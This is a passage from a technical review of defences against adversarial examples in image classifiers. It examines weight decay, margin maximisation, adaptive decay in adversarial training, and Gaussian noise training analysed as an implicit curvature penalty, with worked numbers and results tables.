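Scaling the logits changes the probabilities p_k and therefore the direction of the attack. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the second class has 73% of the total weight on the incorrect classes and the third has 27%. Multiplying the logits by 0.656 changes these shares to 66% and 34%, while multiplying them by 10 gives the second class nearly all of the weight.

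PGD can therefore measure different robust accuracies for two networks that classify every image identically, even when their logits are too small to cause gradient masking. The remedies are again a common logit scale or AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss.

### Experiments with ordinary training

Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early failure with a related penalty, L1. They used it to train a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, on MNIST. Tanay and Griffin recount that a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but had no regularisation benefit.

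Galloway and colleagues say that later papers often relied on this result to dismiss weight decay as a defence. They object that it came from a single trial on a network of unreported architecture, with the penalty on the first layer only, and that adversarial training may have been used at the same time. The 5% figure is also a training error, so it shows that the penalty made the data harder to fit, but does not show that a network with smaller weights is just as easy to fool.

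Tanay and Griffin tried an L2 penalty on LeNet, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image). They trained one version on MNIST with a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and another with 0.1, both for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) at a learning rate of 0.0005. At that rate, the weaker decay alone would shrink the weights by less than 1% over the whole run, so the first network is close to one without decay.

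The network with strong decay had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other. Its training and test errors were about equal, which suggests that it had overfitted less. Its filters were also smoother, and some had become uniformly grey.

Before the attack, Tanay and Griffin set each network's temperature so that its median score on the test set was 0.95, which removes most of the difference in logit scale between the networks. They then took one random image of each digit and targeted the next digit up, with 0 as the target for 9, following the gradient of the target's probability until that probability reached 0.95. The network with strong decay needed larger L2 changes, and the changes made more sense to a human eye.

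Strong decay therefore appears to have improved both accuracy and robustness, which it usually didn't do for the linear classifiers. But the comparison uses only one network at each setting and ten images per network, so it serves more as an illustration than as a reliable measurement of the effect.

Tanay and Griffin had doubts about weight decay in deeper models, having found that it helped less the more non-linear a model was. They thought this limitation might be superficial, and that closer attention to the scale of the logits during training might overcome it. Alternatively, strong non-linearity might be a fundamental obstacle, because weight decay pushes the decision boundary away from an image only to the extent that a linear approximation around that image is accurate.

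A more recent result supports the doubt. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with standard training and, in most runs, a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005. The network misclassified 10.45% of clean test images, but a 40-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255 made it misclassify every training and test image.

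Weight decay of a typical strength can therefore leave a deep network with no robust accuracy at a distortion limit that many CIFAR-10 studies use. The decay may still have increased the distortion needed to fool the network, but a test at a single limit cannot detect this. The coefficient was also far smaller than the 0.1 in the LeNet experiment, although coefficients from different training set-ups are not directly comparable.

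### Training without decay already favours a large margin

Weight decay might add little to a deep network because cross-entropy training favours some solutions over others even without a penalty, a tendency called implicit bias. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens after a homogeneous network classifies every training image correctly. In a homogeneous network, such as the bias-free ReLU network above, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of layers.

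With two classes, labels of ±1 and a single output Φ(θ; x), the margin of an image is yΦ(θ; x). It is positive when the network is right. Larger weights increase the margin without changing any decision, so Lyu and Li divide by the scale of the weights:

normalised margin = min over n of y_n Φ(θ; x_n) / ‖θ‖^L

They proved that a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases during the rest of training, and that the smoothed and exact versions converge.

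As the weights grow, nearly all of the loss comes from the images with the smallest margin, so training turns the weights in directions that increase that margin. This happens because the loss on an image well on the correct side of the decision boundary is roughly exp(−‖θ‖^L × m), where m is the image's normalised margin. For two images with m = 0.10 and m = 0.11, the loss on the first is 2.7 times the loss on the second when ‖θ‖^L is 100, and 22,000 times when ‖θ‖^L is 1,000.

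The proof requires a loss with an exponential tail, which cross-entropy has, and a training loss low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. For ReLU networks, it also assumes gradient flow, meaning gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary steps needs a smooth network, which excludes ReLUs. Under these conditions, the direction of the weights approaches solutions related to the problem

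minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_n Φ(θ; x_n) ≥ 1 for every n

These solutions are KKT points, which satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be minima.

The objective in this problem is the same squared norm that an L2 penalty adds to the loss. Lyu and Li cite an earlier proof that the best weights under an L2 penalty approach the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Very weak decay therefore favours networks similar to those favoured by no decay. A penalty favours a substantially different network only if it is strong enough to compete with the fit to the training data.

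A larger normalised margin can improve robustness. If the output of the network, with its weights scaled to length 1, changes by at most β per unit of L2 distance, then fooling the network on an image takes a distortion of at least its normalised margin divided by β. Lyu and Li tested this by training a convolutional network on MNIST for far longer than usual, raising the learning rate as the loss fell:

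| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

They measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification. Longer training raised robust accuracy on the test set, though hardly at all for distortions below about 0.2. The attack uses differences between logits, so the vanishing cross-entropy gradient is unlikely to explain the improvement.

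However, robustness grew much more slowly than the margin. Between 935 and 10,000 epochs, the margin increased by a factor of 2.6, but robust accuracy improved little or not at all at some distortions. Lyu and Li suggest that β may also have changed during training.

### A large margin can still leave a network fragile

In a linear classifier, an input's distance to the boundary is its margin divided by the weight norm, so for a given margin, smaller weights mean a larger distance. This need not be true in a network with a hidden layer. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that maximising the margin relative to the weights can produce a network that misclassifies inputs after small changes, even when a robust network exists. They analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on nearly orthogonal inputs.

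A small example shows how this can happen. There are 300 training inputs, 150 per class, each with 900 coordinates and length 30, and all at right angles to one another. One network, built as Vardi and colleagues describe, has a separate hidden unit for each input, active only near that input. It classifies every training input with a margin of 1, and changing its prediction on any of them takes an L2 change of more than 7.5. The sum of its squared weights and biases is about 600.

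Another network has only two hidden units. One adds up the overlaps between the input and all the training inputs of the first class, and the other does the same for the second class. This network also has a margin of 1 on every training input, but its squared weights sum to only about 2.3. An L2 change of just over 1.7 makes it misclassify an input. The attacker moves the input away from every training input in its own class and towards every one in the other class. Each overlap changes only a little, but the two units add up all 300 changes.

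The second network achieves the same margin with far smaller weights, so maximising the margin relative to the weights and adding an L2 penalty both favour it. Weak decay would therefore not avoid the problem in this setting.

Vardi and colleagues prove that every KKT point of the margin problem has a similar weakness, whatever the network's width or initial weights. A single perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the class, makes the network misclassify every training input. If the number of coordinates and the number of training inputs both grow a hundredfold, and the inputs stay nearly orthogonal, a robust network can withstand perturbations ten times as large, but the perturbation that makes the trained network misclassify its inputs stays about the same size.

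The theorem assumes two reasonably balanced classes, gradient flow that reaches zero loss, and a limited number of training inputs. If the inputs are exactly at right angles to each other, there can be at most about a third as many inputs as coordinates. Ordinary photographs are much more alike than such inputs, and training sets are often larger than this limit. An extension of the theorem allows any number of training inputs, provided that few of them lie exactly at the minimum margin.

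Vardi and colleagues found in experiments that the same perturbation still changed nearly all the labels when the dataset had many more examples than coordinates. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) also examines the conflict between generalisation and robustness in ReLU networks.

These results remove the main theoretical reason for expecting weight decay to work in deep networks as it does in linear ones, which is that small weights accompany a distant decision boundary. The results do not cover strong decay, which can keep the loss well above zero and prevent the network from reaching a maximum-margin solution.

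### Weight decay combined with adversarial training

The benefits of weight decay are better documented in networks that also undergo adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment seems to be an example, since the training they describe includes 200 epochs of PGD training for both of the networks they compare. These are small convolutional networks, one trained with an L2 coefficient of 0.001 and the other without a penalty. Each has four layers, about 185,000 weights, and no biases or batch normalisation, so the scaling argument applies in full.

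Under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit below 16/255, the network with the penalty was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at a limit of 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without the penalty did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. The attack used the cross-entropy loss, so part of the difference in either direction could come from the scale of the logits.

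The researchers also swapped pixel values at random, treating the three colour channels separately. The L2 penalty improved accuracy at every proportion of swapped values. With 26% of them swapped, the penalised network classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for a much larger network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained and 15.4% for an undefended network. This is good evidence that the penalised network resists random damage, but random swaps are a weak attack.

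The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) is more deliberate. It sets a few pixels at a time to their maximum value, choosing the ones that do most to produce a target label. Galloway and colleagues targeted every wrong label for each image:

| Images | Share of pixel values JSMA may change | Success against the small L2 network | Success against Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
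| 10 | 1% | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 3% | 69% | 81% |
| 10 | 5% | 88% | 89% |
| 100 | 1% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

The small network did slightly better throughout, but the gap at 1% nearly disappeared with 100 images instead of 10. The larger network also has eight times as many layers and about 250 times as many weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner test in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained WideResNets, wide convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack, and varied only the decay coefficient. They evaluated the networks with a strong mixture of attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, at an L∞ limit of 8/255. The last column shows networks also trained on 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier.

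| Decay coefficient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69% | 45.74% | 53.58% |
| 0.00005 | 84.95% | 49.34% | 56.31% |
| 0.0001 | 85.04% | 50.72% | 57.40% |
| 0.0005 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.001 | 85.16% | 50.44% | 58.41% |
| 0.005 | 79.47% | 47.61% | 55.10% |

Without decay, robust accuracy was 5.06 points lower than at the default coefficient of 0.0005, and clean accuracy was about 6 points lower. Decay improved both, unlike the strongest penalties on linear classifiers. Without the extra images, varying the coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference. Even a tenth of the default coefficient recovered 3.6 of the 5.06 points.

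WideResNets use batch normalisation, so the softmax temperature is unlikely to be the main cause. Reduced overfitting is a more natural explanation, although it doesn't fit perfectly. Extra training images should leave less overfitting for weight decay to prevent, yet decay still added 4.83 points when the network was trained with 500,000 extra images.

Weight decay was also only one of several factors. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them, both records in 2020, using larger networks, a smoother activation function and averaging of the weights over training.

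### Robust overfitting and adaptive weight decay

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then declines on new images while the network continues to improve on the attacked training images. When Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, its error under attack was 0.02% on the training set and 58.92% on the test set.

In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) varied the decay coefficient during adversarial training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With small coefficients, robust accuracy on held-out images fell late in training, a pattern called robust overfitting. Large coefficients prevented this but also kept the network from fitting the training data. The best fixed value they found, 0.00089, still allowed some robust overfitting.

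Their alternative recalculates the coefficient at every step:

λ_t = λ_awd ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights, and λ_awd is a constant. The decay part of each step then has a fixed length relative to the gradient part. With λ_awd = 0.022, a gradient of length 0.5 and weights of length 10, the coefficient is 0.0011. If the gradient shrinks to 0.05, the coefficient drops to 0.00011. The algorithm also averages the coefficient slightly over time to steady it, and the extra computation is negligible.

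Ghiasi and colleagues compared the best adaptive setting with the best fixed coefficient on six datasets, using AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, fixed decay | Robust accuracy, adaptive decay | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19% | 50.03% | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 27.15% | 4.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.73% | 19.74% | 3.01 |
| SVHN | 44.16% | 47.10% | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | 78.73% | 79.24% | 0.51 |
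| Flowers | 32.35% | 39.22% | 6.87 |

Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points. The gains are consistent, but the CIFAR-10 baseline is low. Gowal and colleagues obtained 50.80% with the same architecture and a fixed coefficient of 0.0005, slightly more than the adaptive method. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules and numbers of PGD steps in training, so adaptive decay may have partly made up for weaknesses elsewhere in the training.

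Another comparison shows how much depends on tuning. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, an optimiser that looks for regions where the loss is flat. A fixed weight decay coefficient of 0.0005 then gave 22.55% robust accuracy, while adaptive decay gave 29.54%. Retuning the fixed coefficient for ASAM raised its robust accuracy to 26.38%, which closed more than half of the gap.

The weight norm of the networks with adaptive decay was about a fifth as large on CIFAR-10 and a nineteenth as large on SVHN. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller norm may contribute to the reduced overfitting. In layers with batch normalisation, however, the size of the weights does not affect the output, so the smaller norm may instead be a by-product of differences in training.

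### When decay is too strong

Xiao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training and test performance under attack, which gives a theoretical reason why weight norms might matter for robust overfitting. For a network of fixed size, the bound grows with the product of the layers' weight norms divided by the margin. In a bias-free ReLU network with l layers, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies both the product and the margin by c^l, so rescaling a trained network changes neither the bound nor the decision boundary. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds a billion, which makes it useless as a guarantee, though it may still indicate which quantities matter.

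Xiao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had larger weight norms than ordinarily trained ones. They suspect that networks with small weights cannot fit the adversarial examples in the training set. If they are right, strong weight decay hinders adversarial training. In adversarial training, a decay coefficient of 0.004 gave the smallest product of norms, which was still about three times as large as in ordinary training.

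They then raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.009. The gap between training and test performance was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error rose throughout. From 0.006 onwards, the network misclassified more than 5% of the attacked training images. At 0.009 it learned nothing. Training and test errors both reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, so the gap closed only because the network was equally bad on both sets.

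## What Gaussian noise adds to the loss

Gaussian noise on the training images affects the weights only through the loss. Averaged over many draws, small noise has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. For linear regression, this is exactly an L2 penalty on the weights. For a classifier trained by maximum likelihood, the penalty also depends on the predicted probabilities and is close to zero for images that the classifier labels confidently.

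### Averaging out the noise

Noise training draws a new η every time an image comes up, so over many passes it minimises the loss averaged over the noise. The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number y as w · x. With noise, the squared error on one example becomes

(y − w · x − w · η)² = (y − w · x)² − 2(y − w · x)(w · η) + (w · η)²

The middle term averages to zero, because noise is as likely to raise the prediction as to lower it. The last term averages to σ²‖w‖². Training with noise of any size therefore minimises the ordinary squared error plus σ²‖w‖², which is an L2 penalty with λ′ = 2σ².

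Other losses need an approximation. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, assumed that the noise is small and expanded in powers of it. To second order, the loss on a noisy image is

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · η + ½ η · Hη

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The first-order term averages to zero. Every pixel gets its own independent noise, so products of the noise at two different pixels average to zero as well, and only the diagonal of H remains:

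average loss ≈ L(x) + ½σ² tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries. It measures how sharply the loss curves, added up over all the pixels.

Adversarial training has a first-order effect because an attacker chooses the direction of the change to the input. The worst change of L2 length ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) showed in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* that several versions of adversarial training amount to penalising this gradient. Noise training instead penalises the curvature of the loss equally in all directions.

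### The penalty fades on confident predictions

In logistic regression, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is w. The noise therefore adds

½σ² p(1 − p) ‖w‖²

for each image, as Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derived in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*. The table gives this penalty for ‖w‖ = 10 and σ = 0.1, next to an L2 penalty whose coefficient makes the two equal at p = 0.9.

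| Probability of the correct label | Noise penalty | L2 penalty, λ′ = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |

Noise acts like an L2 penalty with a coefficient of σ² times the average of p(1 − p). With σ = 0.1, if every training image moves from p = 0.9 to p = 0.999, that coefficient falls from 0.0009 to about 0.00001.

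The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so confident mistakes add as little as confident correct answers. An image with a probability of only 0.001 for its correct class also adds 0.0005. As Wager and colleagues point out, small weights and confident predictions both reduce the penalty. The two conflict, since larger weights make predictions more confident.

A single noisy copy of an image also gives a poor estimate of the penalty. At p = 0.9, the first-order term has a standard deviation of 0.1, more than twice the penalty of 0.045, so estimating the penalty to within about 10% takes roughly 500 draws. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) pointed out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training with noise needs many more presentations of each example to average over the noise.

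### Pixels that hardly vary

Noise has an advantage over an L2 penalty when engineers normalise their inputs, because the L2 penalty then penalises large weights on low-variance pixels only lightly. If engineers add the noise before normalising, the noise penalty depends on the weights on the original pixels, so it penalises these large weights more heavily.

The 2025 paper *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* treats the same effect as a change in the data, in which noise adds σ² to the variance of the inputs in every direction. In Tanay and Griffin's example of data that hardly vary in one direction, a large tilt changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images. With noise of σ = 0.1, the same tilt changes the predicted class of about 17% of the noisy images. A harmful tilt that hardly affects the training loss without noise therefore affects it a great deal with noise.

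### Several classes

For a softmax classifier, the trace has two parts. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) derived them in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, where the noise imitates the traces that eye movements and heartbeats leave in brain recordings. With independent noise on every input, their result becomes

tr(H) = Σ_k p_k ‖∇ₓz_k − ḡ‖² + Σ_k (p_k − q_k) tr(∇²ₓz_k)

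where ḡ = Σ_k p_k ∇ₓz_k is the average logit gradient, and q_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The first part is the variance of the logit gradients under the predicted probabilities. It is zero if all the logits have the same gradient, because noise then shifts them equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. With two classes, it reduces to the logistic formula. If the logits are again 2, 1 and 0, and their gradients are perpendicular, each with length 10, the variance is 49, which adds 0.24 to the loss at σ = 0.1. With the same gradients but probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, it would add only 0.001.

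The second part comes from the curvature of the logits. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so this part is zero almost everywhere. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) gives this as the reason for using a smooth activation function, which keeps this part from vanishing. Ballyk and colleagues also drop the second part when the predictions are nearly correct, since p_k − q_k is then close to zero.

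Bishop's condition for dropping the term is weaker, because the errors only need to cancel on average and individual ones can be large. With a very large dataset, a flexible enough network meets this condition at the minimum of the loss, where it outputs the average label of the inputs that look like x. A deep network that has memorised a limited training set more plausibly meets the condition of Ballyk and colleagues than Bishop's.

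### Where the approximation fails

A ReLU network has kinks, which an expansion around a single point misses. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, use an exact formula for the average output of a ReLU whose input is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s:

μ Φ(μ/s) + s φ(μ/s)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and φ is its density. If μ = 0 and s = 1, the average output is 0.40, although the output without noise is 0. If μ = 3, the average is 3.0004, so the kink matters only for units whose input is close to zero.

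Alfadly and colleagues avoid sampling noise by training on the loss of the network's average output, and report that this gives as much robustness to noise as training on 3 to 21 times as many noisy images. But this loss is a lower bound on the average loss under noise. In logistic regression, noise leaves the average score unchanged, so their method would add nothing to the loss and would miss the penalty above that real noise adds.

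The approximation also fails when noise moves the score a long way. Consider an image 0.22 from a flat boundary, on the correct side, with σ = 0.1:

| Weight norm | Loss without noise | Small-noise approximation | Actual average loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| 100 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.49 |

Noise limits the weight norm as long as some noisy copies end up on the wrong side of the boundary. It pushes 1.4% of the copies of this image across, and the loss on those copies grows in proportion to the weight norm. The approximation wrongly implies that a classifier can avoid the penalty by scaling up its weights.

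In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) raise the same objection for dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero. Dropout can change the score by a large amount, and the true penalty need not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Wager and colleagues found that the approximation is generally accurate for Gaussian noise in the score, but that it overestimates the penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimates it for very confident predictions.

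For large weights, the noise penalty on an image depends mainly on the image's distance from the decision boundary relative to σ. If that distance is ten times σ, the image adds almost nothing to the penalty, however large the weights are, because its noisy copies practically never cross the boundary.

### Errors in noise and distance to the boundary

Noise pushes an image across a flat boundary only through its component at right angles to that boundary. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. For a correctly classified image at distance r, the error rate under noise is therefore

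error rate = Φ(−r/σ)

An error rate measured in noise thus gives the distance to a flat boundary without any attack:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Distance at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 |

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the 1% row in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noise vector with σ = 0.1 has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A classifier can label 99% of the noisy copies correctly even when an adversarial example lies only 0.23 from the original image, because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the decision boundary.

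For noise training, this means the boundary moves only a few multiples of σ away from an image. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million requires twice the distance, and beyond that the noisy copies provide almost no signal. Moving the boundary farther requires larger noise. An L∞ attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can make a change with an L2 length of 1.74. If all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size, this whole change points straight at the boundary. Keeping the boundary that far away with a 1% error rate in noise requires σ = 0.75, which would obscure most pictures, since pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

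The shape of the noise matters too. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) analysed Gaussian noise with any covariance and found that its spread along the weight vector determines how much noise a linear classifier can withstand. Suppose an engineer keeps the noise's typical length at 5.5 but confines it to 1% of the directions in a CIFAR-10 image. If the weight vector lies within those directions, the standard deviation along it rises from 0.1 to about 1, and a 1% error rate under the noise then implies that the decision boundary is 2.3 away instead of 0.23. But it is hard to know in advance which directions an attacker will use.

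### What curved boundaries change

Real networks have curved boundaries, and curvature can put the nearest error much farther from an image, or much closer to it, than the error rate in noise would imply. If a CIFAR-10 image is at the centre of a sphere of radius 5.54, and all points outside the sphere but none inside are misclassified, about half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are errors, yet no change shorter than 5.54 fools the classifier. If instead the only errors form a ball of radius 1 whose centre is 1.05 from the image, an attacker needs a change of just 0.05, but noise vectors of length 5.5 practically never land in the ball. A low error rate in noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a clean image is far from the nearest error unless the boundary is nearly flat.

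Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how flat the decision boundary must be in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the nearest point on a flat boundary is at distance r, a random direction in d dimensions typically meets the boundary only after a distance of about r√d, most of it parallel to the boundary. Over a parallel distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away by about t²/(2R), which is dr²/(2R) when t is about r√d. For this to be small compared with r, R must be much larger than dr. Their formal condition requires R to be at least 5d times r, which is more than 15,000 times r for a CIFAR-10 image.

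They also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The theory predicts that the smallest successful change is then r√(d/m), so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions would need a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. On 1,000 images for each of four networks, including LeNet on MNIST and VGG-19 on ImageNet, the average change was within 10% of the prediction for every subspace size down to 1% of the dimensions. The decision boundaries were apparently flat enough for the prediction to hold in these subspaces, though a single random direction is a stricter test.

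For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which Gaussian noise caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to 2.33σ for most images, as a flat decision boundary would predict. This was also true of networks trained with noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception, because it withstood small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

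The error rate for one wrong class under noise gives no lower limit on the distance to other wrong classes. In one of their ImageNet examples, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image labelled indri, another wrong class, at only 0.024.

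If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This limit holds for any shape of boundary, and a flat boundary reaches it. At σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, however the network was trained. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit, so making them much more robust on noisy images would require lowering their error rate in noise.

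### Noise in hidden layers

Engineers can also add noise to the activations, the outputs of a network's hidden units. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*. If layer k receives noise with standard deviation σ_k, with the image as layer 0, the main term of the penalty is

½ Σ_k σ_k² tr(J_kᵀ H_z J_k)

where J_k contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations of layer k, and H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, each layer's term is the variance formula from before, with activations in place of pixels. The penalty therefore fades on confident predictions here as well.

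Camuto and colleagues simplify the cross-entropy version by keeping only the diagonal of H_z, which gives Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) times the squared gradient of each logit. This can change the result considerably. With two equally likely classes whose logits have the same gradient g, the exact variance is zero, but the simplified form gives ½‖g‖². If the gradients are g and −g, the exact variance is ‖g‖², but the simplified form still gives ½‖g‖².

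The penalty falls most heavily on the later layers. Noise added at any layer passes through all the layers after it, so in a three-layer network the first layer's derivatives appear in one term of the sum and the third layer's appear in three. Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks with noise and found that the effective weights became smaller towards the output.

Camuto and colleagues also trained networks with the penalty instead of noise, and the test losses followed similar paths. In networks with 256 units per layer, the main term was larger than the remaining terms from the start of training through the first 100 steps. Those checks cover the period before predictions become confident, when the approximation should work best.

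They argue that hidden-layer noise leads to larger distances from the boundary. To first order, the distance is at least

(z_A − z_B) / (√2 ‖J_0‖)

where z_A is the logit of the correct class, z_B is the next largest, and ‖J_0‖ is the root of the sum of the squared derivatives in J_0. In two-layer networks, noise in all layers made J_0 smaller than noise on the input alone. However, scaling down the last layer shrinks the numerator and denominator equally and leaves the boundary where it was, so a smaller J_0 does not by itself imply a larger distance.

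Training can also reduce the penalty from hidden-layer noise without changing the network's outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the first layer's activations are now ten times as large, so the penalty from adding noise of fixed size to them falls by a factor of 100. The input-noise penalty stays the same because the pixels have a fixed scale. An L2 penalty can discourage this rescaling, which is a reason to combine it with hidden-layer noise.

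*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) extends the analysis to the limit of many noisy copies per example. It proves that noise training in this limit is equivalent to ordinary training with a different activation function and a weighted L2 penalty. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) extends the analysis to noise on the weights and derives a similar trace penalty. In a linear network with 50 hidden units, perturbing all the weights at once led to a minimum of the penalised loss, but with 300 units only perturbing one layer at a time came close to a minimum.

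Besides adding a penalty, noise affects the path that training takes. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that noise makes SGD updates skewed and prone to extreme values, which biases training and degrades the network's performance. Minimising the penalty directly, as Bishop suggested in 1995, would avoid this side effect.

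## Noise-trained networks under attack

Noise training moves a flat decision boundary only a few multiples of σ away from an image, so whether it stops an attack should depend on the L2 length of the perturbation relative to σ. It should be able to stop a perturbation of length 2σ, but rarely one of length 30σ. Published results mostly fit this pattern. The exceptions come from tests with weak attacks and from networks that keep adding noise when they make predictions.

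### Random noise in place of adversarial perturbations

To check whether adversarial training depends on the direction of its perturbations, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST with random ones instead. One version added or subtracted ε at random at every pixel. The other added a random value between −ε and ε, with all values equally likely. They then tested the networks on FGSM examples:

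| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random noise changed the error by at most about three percentage points. Neither kind of noise was Gaussian, but to second order the noise penalty depends only on the variance, so Gaussian noise with the same variance would probably have done no better.

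At ε = 0.25, an FGSM perturbation of an MNIST image has length 7. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel has the same length, but hardly any of it points towards the decision boundary. If every weight of a linear classifier has size m, FGSM shifts the score by 0.25 × 784 × m = 196m. The noise typically shifts it by only 0.25 × 28 × m = 7m, because most of the changes cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues add that noise often makes an image no harder to classify, and sometimes makes it easier. They describe adversarial training as a search for the few noisy images that are hard to classify.

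They also credit Gu and Rigazio (2014) with early steps towards networks that resist adversarial examples, but note that no model had yet done so while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean images.

### Gaussian noise as a defence

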